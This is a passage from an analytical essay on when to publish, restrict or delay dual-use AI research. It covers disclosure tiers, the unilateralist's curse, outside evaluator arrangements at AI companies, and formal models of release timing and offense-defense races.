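| Public | Code, evaluation tools, overall results and, where the law allows, data |
| Redacted | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details |
| Vetted recipients | Sensitive material, given only to approved people who try to repeat or break the result |
| Delayed | The existence of the result and the reason for withholding it now, and the material once risks fall or protections exist |

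Delayed release is the closest to sharing with safeguards, because the release date depends partly on the protections. But a company could abuse any restricted level by calling an embarrassing result dangerous. Navaie would therefore have a committee approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. They would have to state in writing who might misuse the material, how likely and harmful the misuse would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level they chose, and when they will reconsider. A public log would name the members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could appeal, and at least half of the members hearing the appeal would have to be new.

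A loophole lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert when the expertise is proprietary. But any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named external reviewer.

The level for vetted recipients is useful only if the recipients check the work, and few people seem to do that now. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. In a separate exercise, raters scored eight papers against the proposed standards and largely agreed, which suggests that people can apply the standards consistently but doesn't show that the standards prevent harm.

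*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, draws on biology, computer security and nuclear research to propose measures that an AI laboratory could adopt alone. Before a major release, researchers would fill out a questionnaire on catastrophic risks. A board with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams would then recommend publishing in full, publishing in part or withholding. The board would need to study perhaps three to ten decisions in full. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might treat the questionnaire as a formality, and that employees on the board might fear retaliation if they oppose a release their bosses want.

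They also propose "responsive release," which deals with the fear of losing credit to a rival. Scientists would time-stamp a finished paper and store it in a private, encrypted repository. If another team published something similar, the scientists would release their paper and use the time stamp to show that they had it earlier. Robert Hooke did much the same in the 17th century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram that only he could explain.

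On its own, responsive release gives defenders no warning, because the paper appears only after someone else has published the danger. If no one does, the authors may choose to publish after a set period. To count as sharing with safeguards, the scheme would have to let vetted defenders read the stored paper in the meantime.

### When safety research makes AI stronger

Tiered disclosure and differential development both assume that people can tell protective knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have argued for years over which kind their own work produces.

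Those who favor secrecy think that understanding a network helps people control it about as much as it helps them improve it. They say present tools may be safe to publish, but only because those tools explain too little to help much with either task. If a tool let someone read off how a Go-playing network chooses its moves and rewrite the method as an ordinary program, it would be a breakthrough for safety and also for anyone who wanted to build better networks. The physics of reactors could not be neatly separated from the physics of bombs, and the theory needed to control neural networks may also be hard to separate from the theory needed to improve them.

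Supporters of publication answer that far fewer people work on interpretability than on making AI more capable, so a paper that helps both groups a little can matter much more to the smaller one. They also say that years of research into the insides of image-recognition networks did little to improve those networks. Their opponents reply that this research is widely taught and may have trained better engineers. Supporters also argue that university researchers are going to publish something, so it may be better to draw them into interpretability than to leave them improving AI directly.

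Much of the disagreement depends on how interpretability research advances. A small group could keep its work private with little loss if one great insight will solve the problem. But if the field advances as software does, through thousands of users who report faults and make small repairs, secrecy would deprive it of the contributions it needs. Some supporters would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let every developer look inside a model. Losing those six months would matter more if Christiano is right that time becomes more valuable as AI grows more powerful.

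The two sides disagree about when to stop publishing, but they are closer on the weakest and most powerful tools than they sound. Few people object to publishing weak tools. Some supporters of publication are unsure about publishing a tool that explained a network completely, because the main reason to publish is to speed up the field, and by then the field would have reached its goal. The same disagreement about timing arose over Bostrom's advice to share early and restrict later.

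In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would bring in Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyze models during training. According to ITPro, Goodfire will look for faults and help with alignment. Its primary audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Finding faults during training helps make a model both safer and better, a double use that the cautious side predicted. But this example doesn't show how much interpretability has added to what AI can do.

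### Restraint binds only those who accept it

A developer that holds back a result can't make its rivals do the same. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by delaying six weeks.

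This objection weakens the case for withholding research more than the case for warning defenders. If a rival publishes what a careful developer kept back, secrecy has only delayed its release, but an earlier warning to defenders still helps them. The objection is therefore a reason to warn defenders early and to expect little from waiting until every safeguard is finished.

Careful developers may not be the first to learn of dangers, since a developer that slows down may lose its lead. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first." A developer can justify almost any speed if it believes that no rival would act as responsibly, and Coxon said the race rested on this belief (Fortune, 2026).

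Amodei replies with what he calls a "Race to the Top," in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to compete. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose his, and that those companies then take much more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

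He offers mostly his own experience as evidence, but there are public examples. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and other leading companies followed with similar policies. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI, but Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the program OpenAI announced in November fell short of that pledge. Competition seems to have done more to spread the promise of access than the access itself.

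Critics had also predicted that public shareholders would discourage Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. Many things move a share price in a day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does count against the idea that they would punish one.

A law could bind developers who don't restrain themselves voluntarily. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A US law wouldn't bind developers in China, and he also proposes international coordination. Until such measures exist, a careful developer can't assume that others will show restraint too.

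### The most optimistic group decides

Even if every developer is careful, one of them may release something harmful by mistake. Bostrom and two co-authors described this problem, the unilateralist's curse, in 2016.

Suppose 20 groups have the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group assesses the risk honestly and independently, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one group releases the result. The risk is this high because the most optimistic group can release the result on its own.

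The calculation assumes that the groups err independently. If they all relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 5 percent. Real groups share some evidence and some blind spots, so the actual risk is probably between 5 percent and the calculated figure.

One remedy is for the groups to pool what they know before anyone acts. Each group should also correct its own judgment by asking, before it publishes, why the 19 others haven't, since their silence suggests that it has missed something. A group can also agree to follow a joint decision even when it disagrees. In the example, if a release needed the approval of any three groups, the chance of a harmful one would fall from 64 percent to about 8 percent. With a majority vote, it would be less than one in a billion.

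Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If a release would do good, and each of 20 groups has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them blocks it. A committee that must be unanimous will therefore suppress useful work. Majority votes guard against both blocking useful work and releasing harmful work.

Secrecy makes these remedies difficult, because a group can't consult others if it doesn't know they have the same result. A public log of restrictions, like Navaie's, would help, since it could show that others had found something similar and held it back. Christiano took a version of the majority test seriously. He wrote that small groups shouldn't act against the consensus about risk, and that majority opposition in a relevant community would make him more skeptical of sharing. He believed that most safety researchers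 agreed with him, but he based this on his own impression of their opinions.

Wasil and colleagues apply the curse to AI laboratories and share Alexander's worry that the least cautious will be the ones to deploy a powerful model. These laboratories differ from the honest groups in the example because a reckless developer may not ask for advice, and may ignore any it receives.

A review board inside each laboratory would only partly help. If boards cut every group's chance of error from 5 percent to 1 percent, the risk in the example would fall from 64 percent to 18 percent. If only half of the groups had boards, the risk would still be 46 percent. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organization might eventually run the board, which would also let it compare plans from different laboratories.

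The same arithmetic limits how widely a developer can share a secret, even with vetted recipients. If 20 recipients each have an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Adding recipients adds defenders but also makes a leak more likely. LLaMA, for example, leaked after Meta shared it with approved researchers.

### Who gets to be called responsible

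The argument gives special authority to careful developers, but so far it is mostly the developers themselves who say they are careful. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, in which they wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

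The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, signed and promoted the statement. The other signatories, who agree on little else, include campaigners for a pause in AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster. Some, such as Igor Babuschkin, have business interests of their own. Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI and now runs another AI company.

Two of their complaints rest on facts that are on the record. Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures, but the company removed that commitment in February 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. In its filing before the share sale, the company described the "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next as a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken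 AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, but whether it did depends on how one interprets its lobbying.

In an earlier case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic, which writes its own policy and can revise it, said that the 2023 version was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said that its current policy defined how capable a model must be to require the fourth level, but the detailed warning tests it had promised in 2023 were still missing.

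Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment on the statement, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). After Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The day after the statement appeared, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. He maintains that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

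Conduct that requires a company to give something up is better evidence than either side's assertions, and Anthropic's conduct is mixed. In February it dropped its promise to pause, but in November it delayed a training run even though no such promise bound it.

Outside evaluators offer another check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, vetted outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. This is a practical example of disclosure to vetted recipients, except that the recipients judge the developer as well as the result.

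The terms vary a good deal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four arrangements at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication rules.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
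|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and employees | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
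| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |

METR and Goodfire also work at OpenAI. Critics say these arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.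 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programs, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Outside researchers need time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI.

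METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a finding that the company's critics can use. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. An evaluator that only flattered its host would be unlikely to publish that estimate. Anthropic is discussing a similar role with Hugging Face, whose co-founder Thomas Wolf signed the statement against it.

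Evaluators can check whether a safeguard exists and whether a company has described its risks honestly, but not what the company will do when restraint becomes expensive. For now, each company also decides which evaluators to admit. Amodei's proposed legislation would require testing by government agencies or by organizations those agencies license. A company might still choose among licensed testers, as it chooses a financial auditor, but it could no longer refuse testing.

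## Formal models of who gains from a release

The case for sharing with safeguards depends on defenders acting before attackers get the same capability elsewhere. Formal models quantify how the best policy changes with the assumed speed of each side, but they can't determine the actual speeds.

### What decides whether a publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe built their 2020 framework without equations, but it contains most of the quantities that later models use.

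In this model, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they could get the result without it and whether they can apply it. They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Even if they can't, the publication helps them only if they read research, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires.

Defenders may also know of the danger already, or be unable to use what they read. Whether they gain from a publication depends on three further factors:

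- How many more people will work on a fix once the result is public.
- Whether an effective fix exists. Decades of research had produced no vaccine for HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, so a paper on making a similar virus would have given defenders little to work with.
- What it costs to spread the fix. A website's owner can repair a flaw for every visitor at once, but protecting oil facilities from drones means guarding each site against an approach from any direction.

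Knowledge meant for defense can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news articles, built a detector for them. When they used the detector to remove the articles it could recognize, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them.

Publishing a result most helps people who can apply it but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this group the "Goldilocks zone." The range of skill it covers depends on the knowledge published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone extends up to strong research groups. If the publication includes a program that breaks into a computer without further work, the zone extends down to people with almost no skill.

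Shevlane and Dafoe ignore the chance that another research group will soon publish the same result. To see why, suppose ten groups are about to make the same dangerous discovery, and each would prefer that nobody published it. If each publishes because it expects the other nine to, all ten publish, and their prediction comes true only because they acted on it. They can avoid this if each decides as if for the whole field. That works less well when some groups ignore the field's norms, because the others' restraint then only delays publication.

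Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, group the factors for AI under six headings, including how easily people can modify a system and how its developer distributes it. Neither list includes weights, so two people can agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

### How long each side waits for a substitute

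Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned several of these factors into a mathematical model in which a laboratory must decide how to release a dual-use AI model. Three groups would use the AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds it. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are spread across many organizations, some with little money or expertise.

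The laboratory has four options:

- Controlled access, through an interface or to approved users only.
- A defender-first window, followed by public release of the weights with safeguards.
- Immediate release of the weights with safeguards, which a skilled user can remove.
- Immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

If the laboratory keeps control, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group's daily chance of getting one stays constant however long it has waited, so the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. If adversaries' rate is 0.95 a year, their chance on any given day is 0.95 divided by 365, or about 0.26 percent. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, or about 13 months at a rate of 0.95. In Commey's baseline, defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months on average.

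A group may have several routes to a substitute, such as stealing the weights, training a copy on the model's answers, buying access through an intermediary or downloading a competitor's model. If the routes are independent, their rates add. Suppose adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.55 from competitors' releases and 0.40 from everything else. Better security at the laboratory can reduce only part of the 0.40.

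Commey counts competitors' releases, which Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude. Each choice suits a different decision. A laboratory that can't influence a foreign rival should expect the rival to publish, but a government or field choosing a common rule should leave out the releases that the rule would prevent. If the rule stopped all the competitors in the example, adversaries' rate would fall to 0.40 and their average wait would rise from 13 months to 30.

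### When restriction favors adversaries

In the simplest version of the model, everyone has the capability from the first day under immediate release, while under control each group has it only after finding a substitute. Commey compares the two policies by adding up each group's time with the capability, counting later time for less. At the baseline discount rate *r* of 0.35 a year, access a year from now counts about 70 percent as much as access today.

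Someone who has the capability from the start and keeps it forever gets 1/*r*, or 2.86 discounted years. Someone who gets it after a wait of *T* years has e^(−*rT*)/*r*. Averaged over all the possible waits for a group with rate *a*, this comes to:

*a* / (*r*(*a* + *r*))

Under restriction, adversaries who find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 get 2.09 discounted years of access, and defenders with a rate of 0.70 get 1.90. Under the formula, the group with the higher rate always gets more time, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

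This advantage is an average, and with these rates defenders still get a substitute first about 42 percent of the time. Restriction also delays the adversaries, who would have had 2.86 years under release. A government might accept a relative disadvantage for defenders in return for that delay.

A policymaker may care more about a particular date. By time *t*, a group with rate *a* still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−*at*). If *q* is how useful the released model would be to the group, immediate release adds an expected *q* × e^(−*at*) to its capability at that date. Take one year and let *q* be 1 for both sides:

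- Adversaries gain e^(−0.95), or about 0.39.
- Defenders gain e^(−0.70), or about 0.50.

Release helps defenders more here because more of them would otherwise have had no substitute. In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), so the gains are closer, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. The gains also shrink over time. After one month, hardly anyone has a substitute, and release adds more than 0.9 for both sides when *q* is 1. After three years, it adds only 0.06 for adversaries and 0.12 for defenders.

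The same expression describes the Goldilocks zone. As a group becomes more skilled, *q* rises because the group can do more with the model, but e^(−*at*) falls because the group is more likely to have found a substitute. Suppose an amateur has a *q* of 0.1 and no other route, a mid-sized criminal group has a *q* of 0.8 and an *a* of 0.3 per year, and a state agency has a *q* of 1 and an *a* of 3 per year. After a year, release has added 0.10 for the amateur, 0.59 for the criminal group and 0.05 for the agency. If the model is easy enough to use that the amateur's *q* is also 0.8, the amateur gains the most.

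The comparison between adversaries and defenders can reverse if they find substitutes at different rates. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the rate is 0.2 a year for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, so after a year release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. Adversaries can gain more from release even when they find substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

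A larger capability gain for defenders also doesn't guarantee a gain in safety. With gains of 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders, the defenders' advantage disappears if a unit of capability does about 1.3 times as much harm in an adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. Counting opportunistic adversaries, who would have had almost no access under control, would lower that threshold.

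### The threshold for release

Commey next asks how fast adversaries must find substitutes before public release does more good than control. Release gives them 1/*r* discounted years with the capability, and control gives them *a*/(*r*(*a* + *r*)). The difference simplifies to:

1 / (*a* + *r*)

At the baseline, this is 0.77 years. It shrinks as *a* rises, because release matters less to adversaries who would soon have a substitute anyway.

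Let *h* be the harm adversaries do in each year with the capability. Let *K* be the net benefit of release from everything else: what defenders and ordinary users gain, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Release is better when *K* is greater than *h*/(*a* + *r*), which means when:

*a* > *h*/*K* − *r*

Suppose *h* and *K* are both 1. The threshold is then 0.65, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within about 18 months on average. If *K* is 0.5 instead, the threshold rises to 1.65, and they would have to find one within about 7 months on average.

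For some values of *K*, there is no threshold. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are large enough to make *K* negative, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If *K* is above 2.86 in this example, release is better even if those adversaries would never find any. Much of the public argument about whether China or criminals will "get it anyway" is about *a*, so it shouldn't change the conclusion of someone who thinks *K* is negative.

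*K* also depends on how much defenders accomplish by working in large numbers. Maintainers of different programs, in different languages and countries, may find problems that a few selected companies would miss. The threshold falls as their participation adds more, provided that release substantially increases how many can take part. This condition holds easily in Commey's baseline, where open release reaches all defenders and controlled access reaches 18 percent.

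Removable safeguards can increase *K* even though sophisticated adversaries ignore them, so showing that an expert can remove a safeguard does not show that it is useless. In the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 percent less effective. Whether safeguards are worthwhile depends mostly on which of these effects changes total harm more.

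### The mathematics of a head start

A defender-first window helps only if selected defenders, after receiving the model, finish deploying their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders finish, *a* the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and *w* the length of the window in years.

For defenders to succeed at time *t*, they must finish then, and adversaries must still have nothing. The chance of finishing around time *t* is proportional to *m* × e^(−*mt*), and the chance that adversaries have no substitute is e^(−*at*). Multiplying these and adding up every moment from 0 to *w* gives the probability of success:

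*m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*w*))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would win a race with no deadline, and the rest is the chance that someone finishes before the window closes.

With a deployment rate of 2.5 and an adversary rate of 0.95, a one-year window succeeds about 70 percent of the time. With rates of 0.5 and 4, it succeeds about 11 percent of the time. Applying the formula to other combinations shows how little a longer window helps when adversaries are fast:

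| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

In the bottom row, a laboratory would fail 8 times out of 9 even if it kept the window open forever. If defenders took five months on average, its chance of success would more than triple. The laboratory would therefore do better to pay for testing and installing repairs than to extend the window.

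The formula describes one typical deployment, so a window could succeed for the organizations in it and still leave everyone else exposed. Commey separately represents the number of defenders reached, but doesn't model leaks from the recipients. Extending the formula to include 40 recipients, each leaking the model at a yearly rate of 1 percent, would raise adversaries' rate from 0.95 to 1.35 and lower a one-year window's chance of success from 70 to 64 percent.

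Defenders may also work more slowly if they have longer. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, studied an older form of the problem, in which a public body decides how long to keep a software flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a repair. They found that makers typically release repairs later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the secrecy period to hurry them. Commey's formula treats the deployment rate as fixed, so it may overstate the benefit of a longer window. If doubling a one-year window to two years led defenders to work half as fast, the chance of success would fall from 70 percent to 56 percent.

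In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann showed that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, disclosure gives them something valuable. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosing individual flaws. That doesn't mean a laboratory should publish the AI model that finds them, because the model can also find flaws that nobody has disclosed.

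### Which policy wins, and how often

In Commey's full comparison, unlike in the formulas above, harm grows disproportionately as adversaries get further ahead of defenders, and the laboratory chooses the best length for the defender-first window, up to two years. At the baseline, the best choice is a window of 1.72 years, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access ranks third, and minimally restricted release ranks fourth by a wide margin. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

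The baseline values are illustrative, so Commey also varied 13 of them together, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges. Every policy was best somewhere:

- Open weights with safeguards won at 43.6 percent of the points.
- The defender-first window won at 31.3 percent.
- Controlled access won at 18.3 percent.
- Minimally restricted weights won at 6.8 percent.

These percentages measure how much of the chosen space each policy covers. They aren't probabilities, because nobody knows whether the real world is more likely to be in one part of that space than another. The choice of ranges alone can make controlled access look like a marginal option or a leading one. It won at only 7.7 percent of the points when Commey narrowed all the ranges, and at 32.3 percent when Commey widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. Minimally restricted weights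 went from 0.5 percent to 10.6 percent.

The comparison within the original ranges is more informative. Commey divided the range of each input into quarters and recorded how often each policy won in them:

| Input | Policy | Wins in lowest quarter | Wins in highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | Controlled access | 25.3% | 12.9% |
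| Opportunistic misuse | Controlled access | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | Controlled access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible losses from the controlled system itself, such as a break-in at the provider | Controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Value of having many defenders take part | Safeguarded open weights | 26.8% | 60.4% |

How soon adversaries will have the capability matters, but less than opportunistic misuse or the benefits of access. This weakens arguments on both sides of the debate, which often treat that timing as decisive.

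Some of the differences between policies are also tiny. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01 units of welfare, whereas the typical margin between the best and second-best policies was 0.227. In some near ties, the best window lasted only a few days, so it was almost the same as immediate release.

These calculations make immediate release look better because they assume everyone can use the weights on the day they appear. In practice, a small organization may lack the hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for running its large open-weight model, Kimi K3. When Commey added delays between release and use to the baseline case, immediate release with safeguards did better than the window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

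### The Oracle's Gambit

Commey treats finishing a defense as a single event, while *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the steps leading to it. The players in its game are a laboratory, a defender and an adversary. The laboratory moves first, deciding how long the defender will have a new AI model before the adversary gets it. It can also release the model to both at once or to neither.

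The defender and the adversary then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, each can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then install it gradually, and Landolt and colleagues assume that coverage grows by about 11 percentage points a week. The adversary needs only to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The adversary can also study a shipped repair to learn what it fixed, then attack users who haven't installed it.

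A better AI model raises the chance that each step succeeds. Landolt and colleagues assigned success probabilities to five models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They worked backward from the last round to find each side's best strategy, and chose the release policy that gave the laboratory the best result. That result improves with the defender's welfare and worsens with every week of delay.

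When both sides always had the same model, better models did little for the defender. Moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and reduced the defender's expected loss only from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that no user has patched. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

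Giving only the defender the newer model had a much larger effect. When the defender used Mythos Preview and the adversary used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the expected loss fell to 9.47 and attack frequency to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the capability gap between the two sides matters more than the capability level they share.

A rough calculation shows why. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these times:

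| Who has which model | Adversary's average time to a working exploit | Defender's average time to ship a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, adversary has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up the defender by three weeks and the adversary by more than four. Giving the defender early access puts the defender ahead. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same calculation has the defender finishing first, in about 35 weeks compared with about 39 for the adversary. The adversary pulls ahead with later models because the chances of success assigned to those models rose faster for attack than for defense.

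For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws at stake, the laboratory's best policy was to give the defender 24 weeks of exclusive access to the new model. This reduced the expected loss by 3.48 compared with immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues also found that the probabilities of writing and testing a repair affected the defender's welfare more than any others, which supports the earlier point about funding the slow steps of defense.

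They then drew new values for the chances 150 times for each of four successive model releases, and early access for the defender was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws. But these draws varied only the models' abilities. Much of the result follows from the game's setup, in which a single defender receives the full model on the first day and the adversary can't steal it or find an equivalent before the window ends. With Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have about a 35 percent chance of getting a substitute within 24 weeks, rising to about 84 percent with a rate of 4.

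The length of the window is even less certain. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 when the game has one flaw instead of two. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, yet Mozilla alone used Mythos Preview to fix 271 in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. The length also depends on the assumed loss from delay, which Landolt and colleagues had no public data to estimate.

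Defenders with early access could find more flaws than they can repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's repairs as a queue. If AI reports 100 flaws a week and the company can repair 60, the backlog reaches 960 after 24 weeks. Overload also makes staff worse at deciding which flaws to repair first. Early access then leaves the company with a long list of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

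*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that attackers may multiply while a flaw remains open. If there is one attacker in the first week and the number doubles every week, a flaw left open for six weeks leads to 63 attacker-weeks of exposure, compared with seven for a flaw left open for three weeks. Halving the repair time removes almost 90 percent of the exposure, so early repairs can reduce exposure far out of proportion to their number.

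### When the shared level matters too

An earlier model gives a different answer about what happens when both sides improve together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, considered a program with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is:

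*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Equal improvements in finding flaws help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. That number falls to 9 when each finds 90, and to zero when both find all 100.

The two models differ because they describe different parts of the problem. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it and that nobody introduces new ones. Landolt and colleagues assume that repairs take weeks to write and install. If installation is the slow part, finding every flaw doesn't protect anyone soon. If AI makes searches thorough and repairs fast, defenders might find and fix every flaw in a program that changes slowly.

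The gap matters in the older model as well. If the attacker and defender each find 50 flaws, the attacker can use 25. If the defender finds 80 and the attacker still finds 50, the attacker can use only 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender benefits when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. This might happen when both use the same AI model, which would favor releasing it widely, as long as defenders can repair the flaws they find before attackers use them.

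### Where the rates come from

Nobody has measured the most important inputs to these models. Commey chose the baseline rates to illustrate how the mechanisms work. Landolt and colleagues got each AI model's chances of success from five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The simulated experts read the results of standard tests and estimated how likely each AI model was to complete a step in a week. The spread of their estimates shows how much the personas disagree, but they could easily share the same mistake because one model played all five.

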